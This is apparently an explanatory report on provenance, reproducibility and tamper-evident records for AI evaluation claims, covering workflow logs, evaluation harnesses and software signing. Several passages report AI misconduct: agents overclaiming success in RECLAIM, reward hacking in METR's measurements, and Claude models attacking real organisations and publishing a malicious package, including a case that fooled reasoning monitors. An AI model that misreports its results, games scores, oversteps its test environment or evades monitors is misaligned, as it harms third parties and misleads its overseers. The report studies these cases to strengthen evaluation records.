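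*All the climate info that disappeared under Trump* (Harvey, 2026) reports that volunteers and non-profit groups have since rescued the assessments in some form. Climate.us, an independent site, hosts a copy of the *Fifth National Climate Assessment* (Crimmins, 2023) with a notice that its content is unaltered. In August 2026 the White House proposed amending the assessment's use of high-emission scenarios, according to *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (Climate.us, 2026). If the government publishes an amended edition, readers will need to know which version a citation refers to. A hash of the 2023 files, published at the time and stored elsewhere, would let anyone confirm that a copy matched the original.

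### Automatic capture with workflow systems

The climate team relied on people to remember what they had done. A workflow system relies on memory much less because it runs the analysis itself. Well-known examples are Galaxy, Snakemake and Nextflow, which biologists use to process genetic data. The scientist declares the input files, program and output files for each step. The system works out the order of the steps, starts each program and can automatically log the command, settings, software version, times and output files.

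Researchers distinguish prospective provenance, the recipe for a computation, from retrospective provenance, the log of what happened when it ran. A useful record has both, since a run may not follow its recipe. For example, the recipe might specify 5,000 prompts while the log contains only 4,900 replies because a server failed.

A workflow system can capture only what passes through it. If a scientist exports a table, corrects three cells in a spreadsheet and imports it again, the log may contain two unconnected files. *Provenance for Computational Tasks* (Freire et al., 2008) describes alternatives. One is to have each program report its own actions, which requires changing the programs. Another is to have the operating system log every file that any program opens. This catches steps outside the workflow, but it produces a mass of low-level detail that is hard to connect to each step's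 scientific purpose.

A log also has to travel with the files it describes. RO-Crate, short for Research Object Crate, is a common way to package them. Soiland-Reyes and colleagues (2022), in *Packaging research artefacts with RO-Crate*, describe a folder containing the data and code plus one text file, which lists the contents and their relations in a form that both people and software can read. For the invented refusal test, part of that file might look like this:

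```
{
  "@id": "#analysis-run-17",
  "@type": "CreateAction",
  "instrument": {"@id": "count_refusals.py"},
  "object": [{"@id": "scores.csv"}],
  "result": [{"@id": "refusal_table.csv"}],
  "agent": {"@id": "#evaluation-team"},
  "endTime": "2026-09-01T14:05:00Z"
}
```

The "instrument" is the program, the "object" is its input and the "result" is its output. A reader who starts from the table can find the script and the scores without asking anyone. The file can also describe data that is not in the folder, for example by giving the address of an archive that restricts access.

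Leo and colleagues (2024), in *Recording provenance of workflow runs with RO-Crate*, extended the RO-Crate format to three levels of detail. The simplest describes one or a few programs run by hand, the next describes the run of a whole workflow, and the most detailed covers every step inside it. They report working versions for six workflow systems, so a reader can compare runs from different software without learning each system's log format. An RO-Crate package, like a hash or a signature, does not show that its contents are true.

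### Nanopublications

Nanopublications attach provenance to a single assertion, which is usually where a reader starts, whereas a crate describes a set of files. *The anatomy of a nanopublication* (Groth, Gibson and Velterop, 2010) set out the idea. The usual format has three parts: the assertion, its provenance and the publication information. The assertion might be that a certain gene is associated with a certain disease. The provenance gives its source, such as an experiment or a program that extracted it from an article. The publication information records who created the nanopublication and when. Software can then collect thousands of assertions about one gene and sort them by the kind of evidence behind each.

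Many nanopublications also carry a hash of their content in their web address, a method that Kuhn and Dumontier proposed in 2014. If someone changes a word of the assertion, the content no longer matches the address. An author who finds an error publishes a new nanopublication that marks the old one as superseded, and anyone with a copy of the old one can still check that it is unaltered. Under such a scheme, a reader with a copy of the earlier GPT-6 Astra card could still check that the HealthBench scores OpenAI later replaced appear as they were published.

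The nanopublication format suits narrow safety claims better than broad ones. "This snapshot refused 4,930 of these 5,000 prompts in this harness" would make a good nanopublication. "The risk of catastrophic harm is low" could be put in the same format, but its provenance would have to point to a long argument. Even a narrow claim may have thin provenance, because naming an article as the source satisfies the format whether or not the article can be checked.

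### Running published code again

A good chain should let someone repeat the computation. Researchers have tested this in three large studies by downloading published code and running it automatically. Two studies used Jupyter notebooks, which combine code, text and results in one document, and the third used scripts in R, a language for statistics.

*A Large-Scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (Pimentel et al., 2019) covered about 1.4 million notebooks collected from GitHub. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (Samuel and Mietchen, 2024) covered only notebooks connected with biomedical papers. *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* (Trisovic et al., 2022) used R files from more than 2,000 datasets that researchers had deposited to support their work.

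| Study | Files run | Finished without error | Same results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pimentel and colleagues | 863,878 notebooks | 24.1% | 4.0% |
| Samuel and Mietchen | 10,388 notebooks | 11.6% | 8.5% |
| Trisovic and colleagues | Over 9,000 R files | 26% | Not part of the headline test |

The results that could not be reproduced were not necessarily wrong. GitHub contains a lot of homework and abandoned experiments, and an exact comparison of outputs can fail because a notebook prints today's date or draws random numbers. An expert could also repair many of the broken files in an afternoon. When Trisovic and colleagues used a program to fix some common problems, such as folder names that existed only on the author's computer, the share of files that finished running rose from 26% to 44%.

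In Samuel and Mietchen's sample of published notebooks, the main obstacle to reproducing results was getting the code to run at all. They began with 27,271 notebooks, of which 15,817 were in Python and came with a standard list of the other software they needed. For about a third of these, the listed software would no longer install. Of the 10,388 whose software did install, almost nine in ten stopped with an error, often because the list omitted some software or the folder lacked a data file. Only 1,203 ran to the end, and 879 of those gave identical results.

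Shared code without a working environment is weak evidence that others can reproduce a result. A list of required software has gaps that the author never notices, because everything is already installed on the author's own machine. The usual remedy is a container, a file that packages the code with the exact software it needs. The author can test the container on a clean machine before publishing. However, a program that calls an outside service will still break when that service changes.

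### RECLAIM

If most published code fails for mundane reasons, AI agents might be able to repair it. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested this in September 2026 on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, it set in advance one result to reproduce, the margin that would count as success and a limit on computing time. One target was 79.42% accuracy in classifying satellite images. The agent received the paper and whatever its authors had released, and had to install the software, fix the errors and run the experiment.

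Salunkhe and colleagues sorted the papers by what the authors had made public, then ran four AI models once on each paper.

| Released by the paper's authors | Papers | Best agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | 33 | 27% |
| No code | 33 | 15% |

Across all four models, 73 of 400 attempts succeeded. The strongest agent succeeded on 41% of papers with everything and 27% of papers without code, but with about 33 papers in each group, the difference could be chance. The average failed attempt used only 29% of its computing budget, so computing time was not the constraint. The average attempt cost about $12 in model use and computing time. The agents' most common mistake, made in 63 attempts, was to rebuild a method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

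These rates are a poor guide to what AI can do now. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models to limit costs, and they had no human attempts for comparison. In 76 cases the agent ran the experiment faithfully but got a number outside the margin, and nobody can tell whether the agent, the hardware, chance or the original paper was responsible. The pattern across the groups is more informative. Recent models succeed almost every time on an older test restricted to papers whose released code already worked, so much of the difficulty comes from what authors leave out. Only 20 of RECLAIM's 100 papers gave enough detail for Salunkhe and colleagues to read off the computing time needed. For seven papers, the released model card or settings file contradicted the paper.

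The grading method itself uses provenance. A separate AI model treated each agent's report as a set of unverified claims and traced every number to the execution that produced it. A number copied from the paper scored zero. This checking was necessary because the agents' claims of success, 128 in all, were unreliable. One model claimed 43 successes, but the grader confirmed only 10 of its runs. The strongest agent claimed too few, 19 when the grader confirmed 27. Three people also graded the runs without seeing the AI grader's scores, and its verdicts on success agreed with theirs fairly well (0.82 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

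### Secret weights, secret tests and a commercial stake

AI evaluations suit automatic capture at least as well as most science does. The harness already sends every prompt and collects every reply, so it can log them as a workflow system would. RECLAIM also shows a practical way to handle randomness. An agent will not take exactly the same steps twice, so Salunkhe and colleagues released the transcripts and outputs of their runs. Outsiders can therefore repeat the grading even though they can't reproduce the runs exactly. A developer could do the same when reporting a refusal rate. Developers could also adopt, without new technology, the templates for staff and the outside reader for early drafts that the NASA team wanted for climate reports.

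The weights are a harder problem because the developer keeps them private. A sceptic could download the data at the end of the sea level chain from public archives, but the chain behind a system card ends in a model snapshot that a reader can't run, even with a perfect identifier for it. When RECLAIM's papers lacked weights, the agent could train the model again, but an outsider cannot retrain a leading commercial model. Access through a paid service is a partial substitute, as long as the company keeps the same version available. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers that needed paid services, so their results don't cover the case most like a system card.

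Publishing a set of test prompts can change the next AI model, because the prompts may end up in its training data. Climate scientists never had this reason for secrecy, since publishing a sea level series does not change the sea. Some questions about weapons would be dangerous to publish anyway. An RO-Crate can describe files of secret prompts without including them, but the reader then depends on someone with permission to read them.

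The tools in this field are mostly designed for authors who want an accurate record but are too busy to keep one. That fits the climate assessment, where the gaps came largely from poor notes. But a developer that sells the model it is testing has a financial interest in the score. It might run a test with four different harnesses and publish only the most favourable result. A complete and accurate workflow log of that run would still be misleading, because it would omit the other three. A developer usually also controls the website that holds its records, as the US government controlled globalchange.gov, so other organisations need to hold copies if the chain of evidence has to outlast a change of policy.

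## What must be recorded about an evaluation, and which tools record it?

Published scores for LLaMA 65B, a 2023 model from Meta, on the knowledge test MMLU include 63.7 and 48.8. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the harness, the software that runs the test. Harnesses differ in how they present questions and extract answers, so the same model can get different scores. Readers therefore need a record of the whole set-up to interpret a score.

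The record should identify the snapshot, the harness, the tools, the budget, the sampling settings, and the versions of the prompt set and grader. It should also list any runs excluded from the score and include the transcripts.

### How each item can change a score

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) puts another item before all of these, the claim that the evaluators want to support. The claim may be that a model has some ability, that one model outperforms another, or that safeguards resist attack. A comparison needs the same harness, or the same fixed set of harnesses, for both models. An estimate of what a model can do needs the strongest harness that a capable user would reasonably use, because a plain shared one may understate the ability. A low score from a fair comparison can therefore be poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

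The snapshot matters because one product name can cover two sets of weights, as "GPT-5.6 Sol" did after its August update. The record should also name the service or software that ran the weights, because the same weights can produce different results with a different provider or software version, as Batzner and colleagues point out.

The harness can determine whether an ability appears in a test at all. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking exercises when the harness used compaction, which keeps a task's important details as the run gets longer. Readers can't correct for the harness with a fixed adjustment, because its effect depends on the model. Batzner and colleagues ran two versions of Claude Opus in two harnesses on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, substantially raised one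 version's accuracy and lowered the other's.

OpenAI suggests its own open-source Codex as a shared harness for comparing coding agents. It may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' models, so readers need to know which harness the evaluators chose. The record should also list the tools the model had, since a model with web search, for example, can look up an answer that it would otherwise have to work out.

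The budget is the amount of text, time or money that a model may use on a task. Evaluators often measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a simulated hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should describe such a score as performance under that harness and budget, not as the limit of what the model can do. A developer that cited only the 10-million-token result would understate what attackers with larger budgets could do.

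OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. If an attack works in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $10, an attacker pays $500 per success on average. That is not much of an obstacle to a criminal, even though a 2% success rate looks reassuring.

The sampling settings include the temperature, the maximum length of a reply, the amount of reasoning the model may do and the number of attempts. A short maximum length could cut off a reply before the harmful part, and the grader might then count it as safe. The number of attempts can matter more. In the invented test from earlier, the model refused 98.6% of 5,000 harmful requests. If every attempt had the same independent 1.4% chance of getting through, someone who tried ten times would have about a 13% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.986¹⁰). Real requests vary, so the true figure would differ, but a reader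 can't estimate it without knowing whether the developer made one attempt per request or several.

A prompt set needs a version or, better, a hash, because the same name and settings may produce different prompts. Batzner and colleagues tried to repeat a test from Stanford's HELM project in which a model decides whether two product listings describe the same item. They used the same settings as the official run, but a change in the data-processing software had altered the order of the rows. As a result, their run selected different examples, and they could not compare the two sets of scores.

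Graders change too, especially when the grader is an AI model that its provider updates. If a new version of the grader in the refusal test marked 1% of the 4,930 refusals as revealing some of the requested information, about 49 more responses would count as failures, and the refusal rate would fall to 97.6% even though the tested model had not changed.

Even a fixed formula can be ambiguous. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, is *e* raised to the power of the model's total prediction error per unit of text length. Lower is better. From the same total error, one evaluation program gives Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47 because it measures length in tokens, while another gives 8.79 because it measures length in words. Anyone who compared the 8.79 with another model's token-based score would wrongly conclude that Llama had done badly.

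Exclusions can change a result as much as any setting. METR measures how long a task a model can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time the task takes a human. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some successes came from reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

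Suppose 60 of the 70 non-refusals in the refusal test were crashed runs with no reply. If the developer drops them, the refusal rate rises from 98.6% to 99.8% (4,930 out of 4,940), and the number of failures falls from 70 to 10. Dropping them is reasonable if the crashes were random. But detailed harmful answers are often longer than refusals, so a time limit might mostly have stopped runs in which the model was complying. If all 60 would have ended in harmful answers, the correct figure would still be 98.6%. A reader can choose between these figures only if the record shows how many runs the developer dropped and why.

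Transcripts let a reader check the rest of the record, for example whether the model had the tools listed and whether the grader applied its rules sensibly.

OpenAI wrote its playbook for outside evaluators and allows them to leave out details for security or confidentiality. It asks them to specify the safeguards in their reports, but its own later GPT-6 Astra card didn't do this for its prompt injection test.

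### Why identical settings can give different outputs

Even a complete list of settings may not be enough to reproduce a transcript. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random. A fixed random seed makes these choices repeatable, and a temperature of zero removes the randomness by making the software always pick the most probable token. Two runs at temperature zero can still differ, usually because of rounding.

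Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can affect its result. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0, because the computer rounds the 1 away in the first addition. If it does the subtraction first, the answer is 1. A language model adds many numbers to produce each token, and a commercial server handles several customers' requests as a batch, whose size can change the order of the additions. The effect is normally tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks higher, and every later token depends on that choice. The same prompt can therefore produce two replies that begin identically and end up quite different, because the server was handling a different number of requests each time.

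Deterministic inference means running a model so that the same input always gives the same output. The software performs additions in a fixed order, whatever the batch size. This usually makes the model slower, and the guarantee normally holds only for the same weights, software version and type of chip. An auditor with access to all three can rerun a prompt and compare the new reply with the original character by character. Any difference means that the set-up has changed. With ordinary inference, the auditor has to judge whether two different replies are similar enough to have come from the same set-up.

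Determinism does not make a measurement more precise. Deterministic reruns of the refusal test would always give 4,930 refusals, but another random seed might give 4,921 or 4,938, so readers would still need a margin of error.

Reruns often disagree for more mundane reasons. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared the results with the official records, question by question. On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores matched, and random sampling could explain the rest. On one reasoning test, the Pythia model's official replies were empty and scored zero, while its replies in the rerun had text and scored low. The published zeros came from a fault in how someone had run the model, which Batzner and colleagues could see because HELM had released the individual replies. They add that such a comparison can't always identify the cause of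 a mismatch if the record omits details of how the model ran.

### When the stated settings are wrong

A developer can also record a setting incorrectly without knowing it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the environments, the machines were connected to the internet.

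Neither company noticed until late July, when Anthropic reviewed its transcripts because OpenAI had disclosed a similar problem. Anthropic found that Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations, in six of the 141,006 runs in which it might have reached the internet. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of code. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it.

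A record based on the prompts and the test plan would have listed internet access as "none" for all these runs. The transcripts contained evidence that this was false, but someone had to look for it. A wrong setting like this also affects what a score means, because a model with internet access has resources that an offline hacking test is supposed to withhold.

In a longer assessment in September, Anthropic reported that its first review had missed a set of transcripts from environments with internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering material for METR. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. It had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity. A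 developer therefore needs a full inventory of its runs, as well as their transcripts, to check a stated setting.

The part of a transcript that a checker relies on also matters, because a network address is better evidence about the environment than the model's opinion of it. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, would have caught the incidents. The monitors would have missed the one with Mythos 5, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation also persuaded them.

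The saved transcripts also allowed Anthropic to restart Mythos 5 from points in the middle of its run and edit the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic had said in July that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After these experiments and other analysis, it decided that it should not have made such a strong claim based on the models' own statements. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so outsiders can examine that run.

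According to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic's testing partners must now verify before every evaluation that the environment is isolated. An evaluation record could include the result of that check, such as a failed attempt to connect to an outside address, alongside the environment's stated setting.

### Experiment trackers

The tools that make these records cover different parts of the provenance chain. Experiment trackers, such as MLflow and Weights & Biases, work near the beginning. Engineers use them during training to log the settings, code version, training progress and output files. Add-ons can express this information in the W3C's PROV vocabulary. MLflow2PROV extracts a PROV graph from MLflow's logs and the code's history, while yProv4ML writes PROV files as the training program runs. In the refusal example, such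 a tool could supply the record that connects the model snapshot to the training run.

A tracker logs what engineers configure it to log. It can record a model's training and the tests that the same team runs, but it doesn't link them to the sentence that a different team later writes in a system card. Companies normally keep these logs on private servers, so a PROV export helps an outside reader only if the company releases it.

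### Inspect

Inspect is UK AISI's open-source software for running evaluations, and it logs every run. The institute uses it for its own tests, and METR moved to it from an older system, Vivaria. METR enlarged its task set at the same time, announced both changes and retested models under the new set-up, so that readers would not mistake a change of software for a change in the models.

UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the contents of a log. For the refusal test, a few of the main entries might look like this:

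```
task: harmful_requests      task_version: 3
model: example-lab/model-a
dataset: harmful_prompts    samples: 5000
revision: commit 4f2c91e    dirty: false
token_limit: 20000
total_samples: 5000         completed_samples: 4940
```

The "revision" gives the commit. If "dirty" is true, someone had changed the code without saving a new version, so the commit does not fully identify what ran. The total number of samples exceeds the number completed by 60, which is the number of runs that crashed. The log also records how many samples each grader scored and how many it did not. Inspect has an option to score crashed samples like any others, and the log records whether the evaluators had turned it on.

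The log also lists the software package versions, the sampling settings and the limits on time, tokens and cost. If someone changes a limit during a run, Inspect records the new value and who changed it. Each sample has a full transcript with the prompt, messages, tool calls, errors, retries and scores, plus the limit that stopped the run, if any. A user can export the whole configuration and run the test again with two commands.

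According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect writes a log even if a test fails, and a retry creates a new log without overwriting the old one. When a reviewer corrects a score with the built-in editing function, the log keeps the original value along with the reviewer's name and reason. This is a good record of an honest team's exclusions and changes of mind, but it offers less protection against a dishonest team because anyone with the file can alter and resave it.

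A log may have gaps even if nobody tampers with it. By default, Inspect keeps the raw messages to and from the model's provider only for the first few calls and for errors. Bugs in the logging software can also leave gaps. UK AISI's release notes list fixes for agent commands that could bypass the transcript and for events that Inspect had dropped from the record, so a reader who relies on an old log needs to know which version of Inspect produced it.

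An Inspect log records the model's name and the dataset's name, location and sample labels, but its standard fields include no hash of the weights or the prompts. If the developer replaced the weights behind "model-a" the day after the test, the log would not show that the tested snapshot was gone. The log also records the score, but nothing in it points to the sentence in the system card that reports the score.

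UK AISI also offers a scanning tool that reviews transcripts for misconfigured environments, refusals and signs that a model detected it was being tested. Such a scan could find problems like the misconfiguration in Anthropic's tests.

### Every Eval Ever

Evaluators use many different harnesses, so readers must convert results to one format before comparing them. Every Eval Ever provides a common format and a public database, and Batzner and colleagues describe it as a translation layer on top of existing harnesses. Researchers at IBM, Hugging Face, the Technical University of Munich and elsewhere lead the project, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results that originally came in 31 formats.

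Each record describes one run of one model. The invented refusal test would fill the nine main fields like this:

| Field | Content | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| schema_version | Version of the format, such as 0.2.2 | Yes |
| evaluation_id | A unique label for this run | Yes |
| evaluation_timestamp | When the test ran | No |
| retrieved_timestamp | When someone created the record | Yes |
| source_metadata | The developer, reporting its own test | Yes |
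| eval_library | Inspect, and its version | Yes |
| model_info | example-lab/model-a, and perhaps the service that ran it | Yes |
| evaluation_results | 98.6%; higher is better; which prompt set; perhaps the temperature and other settings | Yes |
| detailed_evaluation_results | Location, hash and number of rows of a file with all 5,000 replies | No |

The last field is the most valuable for tracing a claim because it links the score to the individual replies, and the hash shows whether the file has changed since someone made the record. Each row in that file can also have a hash of the prompt and its reference answer, so a reader can tell whether two laboratories asked the same question. But the field is optional, as are the temperature and the other sampling settings. The designers accepted partial records because a stricter format would have excluded most existing results.

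Most of the database consists of results copied from publications. About 71% of the runs come from alphaXiv, a website for reading and discussing research papers. The project's guide, *every eval ever*, includes an example record for Qwen2.5-Math-72B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with a score from a Hugging Face leaderboard. The record's November 2025 timestamp is when the score was copied, not when the model was tested. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, reviewers of the format noted that the test date is often unavailable for such results.

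The inference platform, meaning the service that ran the model, is also unknown for more than 98% of the runs. Only 23% of records include the temperature, averaged across the 31 formats so that the biggest sources don't dominate. So most records can be traced back only to a leaderboard or a table in a paper.

Converting logs can also introduce errors. The project supplies programs that convert logs from Inspect, HELM and lm-eval-harness. When a sample from lm-eval-harness has no numerical score, the converter enters a score of zero and marks the answer incorrect. If that happened to the 60 crashed runs in the refusal test, they would look like 60 failures to refuse. A reader would have to check the original log to discover the error.

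The project handles corrections better than most system cards do. Contributors cannot change a record after the database accepts it. To correct one, they add a new record, and the old one stays with a pointer to its replacement. If two valid tests give different results, as with LLaMA 65B, the database keeps both without marking either as correct.

### Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards, the tool behind the audit of about 100,000 scores described earlier, takes its test results from Every Eval Ever and adds descriptions of the benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues designed it for people who start with a claim and want to know what is behind it. Take the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems. The tool resolves it to a path with five levels:

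```
family:     MATH
composite:  artificial_analysis
benchmark:  MATH-500
split:      advanced-math
metric:     accuracy
```

The path shows that the figure comes from one part of one version of MATH, reported in a collection of tests by the company Artificial Analysis. A score on another part would have a different path, so readers would be less likely to confuse the two.

The tool then computes four signals: reproducibility, completeness, comparability and provenance. The audit's figures on missing settings, thin documentation and conflicting scores are based on the first three. For a single result, the tool lists any missing settings and, where scores conflict, the settings that differ between them. The provenance signal shows whether the developer or an outsider reported the result, and lists the benchmark's known risks.

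Researchers and policymakers can view the same record in different ways. The research view lists each missing setting by name. The summary view, which is the default, describes the gap in a sentence, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 potential users and report generally positive reactions, but they have not yet systematically tested whether the tool helps people make better judgements.

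Evaluation Cards cannot trace a result further than its source does. For GPT-5, the path leads to a metric, and a reader who wants the transcripts still depends on whoever ran the test. The provenance signal relies on contributors' own reports of their relationship to the developer. The tool also maps name variants such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613" to stable identifiers, so that one model does not appear as several. This is risky because a general name like "gpt-4" can refer to different snapshots at different times. If a source gives only that name, later processing cannot recover which snapshot it tested.

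### Hugging Face Community Evals

Hugging Face also collects scores on its model pages. The owner of a benchmark adds a file that specifies how to run it, in a format based on Inspect. Scores go into a separate file in the model's own folder, and the site displays them on the model's page and on the benchmark's leaderboard. Developers can post their own scores, and anyone else can propose one. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, which calls the feature a work in progress, gives this as an example of a complete entry:

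```
- dataset:
    id: Idavidrein/gpqa
    task_id: gpqa_diamond
  value: 0.412
```

That is a score of 41.2% on a set of difficult science questions. The date, the source, the dataset version and notes on the set-up are optional. The dataset version is a hash, so including it identifies exactly which questions the model faced. The format has no equivalent field for the model version.

Badges show what kind of support a score has. "Source" means the entry links to logs or another origin, and "community" means an outsider proposed the score and the model's owner has not yet accepted it. "Verified" requires a valid cryptographic token, which an evaluator can get by running the test with Inspect on Hugging Face's computing service.

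Of the features in these tools, the verified badge comes closest to an outside guarantee that a run took place. It does not show that the evaluators chose a sensible harness or a large enough budget, or that they published every run they tried. It also does not cover tests that a company runs on its own servers, where developers of private models do much of the testing behind their system cards.

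## How can signed records tie a model to its data, code and runs?

Evaluation logs are easy to alter, and they often fail to identify the exact weights or prompts behind a score. Software has a similar problem, because customers can't tell from a finished program which source code it came from. In 2020, investigators discovered that attackers had broken into the system that SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, used to turn source code into finished programs. The attackers had added a back door to its updates, which SolarWinds then signed with its own key. Customers who checked the signature could confirm that the file came from SolarWinds, but not how the company had made it.

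Software engineers now have tools for signing both a program and a record of each step in making it. The same tools could connect a system card to the training and testing behind it.

### in-toto and SLSA

An attestation is a signed statement about how someone produced a file or result. in-toto, an open-source framework, identifies the inputs and outputs of each step by hash. For the invented refusal test, simplified attestations for two steps might look like this:

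```
step:      run refusal test
signed by: evaluation team
inputs:    prompts         sha256 8c1f...
           model weights   sha256 41d9...
           harness         commit 4f2c91e
outputs:   run_logs        sha256 b730...

step:      grade transcripts
signed by: grading team
inputs:    run_logs        sha256 b730...
           grader          sha256 05ea...
outputs:   scores          sha256 e92c...
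```

The hash of the run logs links the two steps, so editing a transcript after the test would break that link. To trace the model back to its training run, a reader would look for an attestation that lists the model weights as its output.

Matching hashes show only that the records fit together, and a forger could invent a whole set that fits. The project's owner therefore also signs a layout, a plan that lists the steps, their order and who may sign each one. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) explains that users can then check that only the expected parties carried out the steps, in the expected order. A checking program would reject the refusal test's chain if a step was missing or the wrong team had signed it.

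An authorised engineer can still sign a false record. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) ranks builds, the processes that turn source code into finished programs, by how hard their records are to falsify. Each level includes the requirements of the one below.

| Build level | Requirement | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record describes how the build happened | Catches honest mistakes, but is easy to forge |
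| 2 | A hosted service runs the build and signs the record | Exposes changes made after the build |
| 3 | The service isolates each build and keeps its signing key away from the code it runs | Makes tampering during the build much harder |

SLSA's build levels don't cover AI evaluations, although Spoczynski and colleagues report some early use of them for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. On a similar scale for evaluations, an engineer who ran the refusal test on a laptop and wrote up the record would reach level 1. Level 3 would require a service that kept its signing key out of reach of the harness and the model, which matters when a test lets an AI agent run commands. Even then, outsiders would have to trust whoever ran the service, which for a private model is usually the developer.

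### Sigstore and transparency logs

Signing depends on secret keys, which engineers can lose and thieves can copy. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. The engineer logs in with an existing account, such as a work email account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new temporary key to that account for about ten minutes. The engineer's software hashes the file, signs the hash and deletes the key. Sigstore's public log, Rekor, records the signature, so anyone can later confirm that someone using that account signed the file while the certificate was valid. An intruder who took over the account could still sign in the engineer's name, but the signature would appear in the public log.

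The code libraries PyPI and Maven already use Sigstore, as does Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) calls it the most widely deployed tool of its kind, although the users interviewed described difficulties with it.

Rekor is a transparency log, a public list whose operator can add entries but can't change or delete them without detection. It arranges the entries in a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. In a log with eight entries, where h1 is the hash of entry 1 and H means "hash these together", the tree is:

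```
C = H(h1, h2)   D = H(h3, h4)   E = H(h5, h6)   F = H(h7, h8)
A = H(C, D)                     B = H(E, F)
root = H(A, B)
```

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies only h4, C and B. The reader hashes entry 3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get D, combines C with D to get A, and combines A with B to get the root. If the result matches the root the operator signed, entry 3 is in the log. The proof needs three hashes because the log has 8 entries, and 8 is 2³.

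A log with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 rounds of pairing, so a proof contains 20 hashes. Each SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so the proof is 640 bytes. Sending the hash of every entry instead would take about 34 megabytes. Doubling the size of the log would add one hash to the proof.

Another short proof can show that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order. Outsiders who save old roots can therefore catch an operator who changes the earlier part of the log. They also need to compare their roots with each other's, since a dishonest operator could show different versions of the log to different people.

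Suppose the developer enters the hash of its refusal-test logs on 1 September 2026, and independent monitors save that day's root. In December, anyone with the logs and the 640-byte proof can confirm that the logs existed by 1 September and have not changed since. The proof does not show that the transcripts are true, because the operator never inspects the logs themselves. It also does not show that they are complete, because the developer may have run the test several times and logged only one run.

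An entry can contain only a hash, which keeps the prompts private, but a short or predictable record can be guessed and checked against its hash. If the developer logged only the hash of the refusal count, anyone could hash every number from 0 to 5,000 and find the match. The developer can prevent this by appending a long random number to the record before hashing it, and revealing that number when it shows the record to an auditor.

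### Signed models

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a specification for signing AI models. A program hashes every file in the model's folder, and the publisher signs the list of hashes with either a Sigstore identity or an ordinary key. *Sentry* (2025) applies similar signatures to datasets as well as models.

NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalogue this way. However, *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking the signatures at download is still manual. Red Hat ships a tool that can automatically check a model's signature before a program on Kubernetes starts using it, but only if an administrator has labelled the program for checking.

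Model signing could fill a gap in evaluation records by showing that a developer tested the snapshot it released. The signed model, the test log and the system card would all need to include the same hash of the weights. This works best for models with public weights, because outsiders can't hash weights they don't have.

Even when a model's weights are public, many people run a different file from the one the developer signed. They download a quantised version, usually made by someone else, which stores the weights with fewer digits so that the model fits on a smaller computer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether an outsider could recreate such a file exactly from the inputs on record. They examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of these files on Hugging Face, of which 198 were usable.

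None of the 198 quantised models came with enough information to rebuild its file exactly, because none recorded the build environment, meaning the compiler, chip type and arithmetic settings. The file format has no field for it. Only 19 of the model cards gave the version of the quantising software. By comparison, volunteers can rebuild more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a free operating system, and get identical files.

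The result reflects poor records more than any technical barrier. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the quantised files in four of the collections. Using only the information on the cards, they reproduced none of the files of the main type they tested. When they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight target files exactly on a common type of chip. One of these settings controls how the compiler rounds certain sums, and fixing it made the files identical across the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

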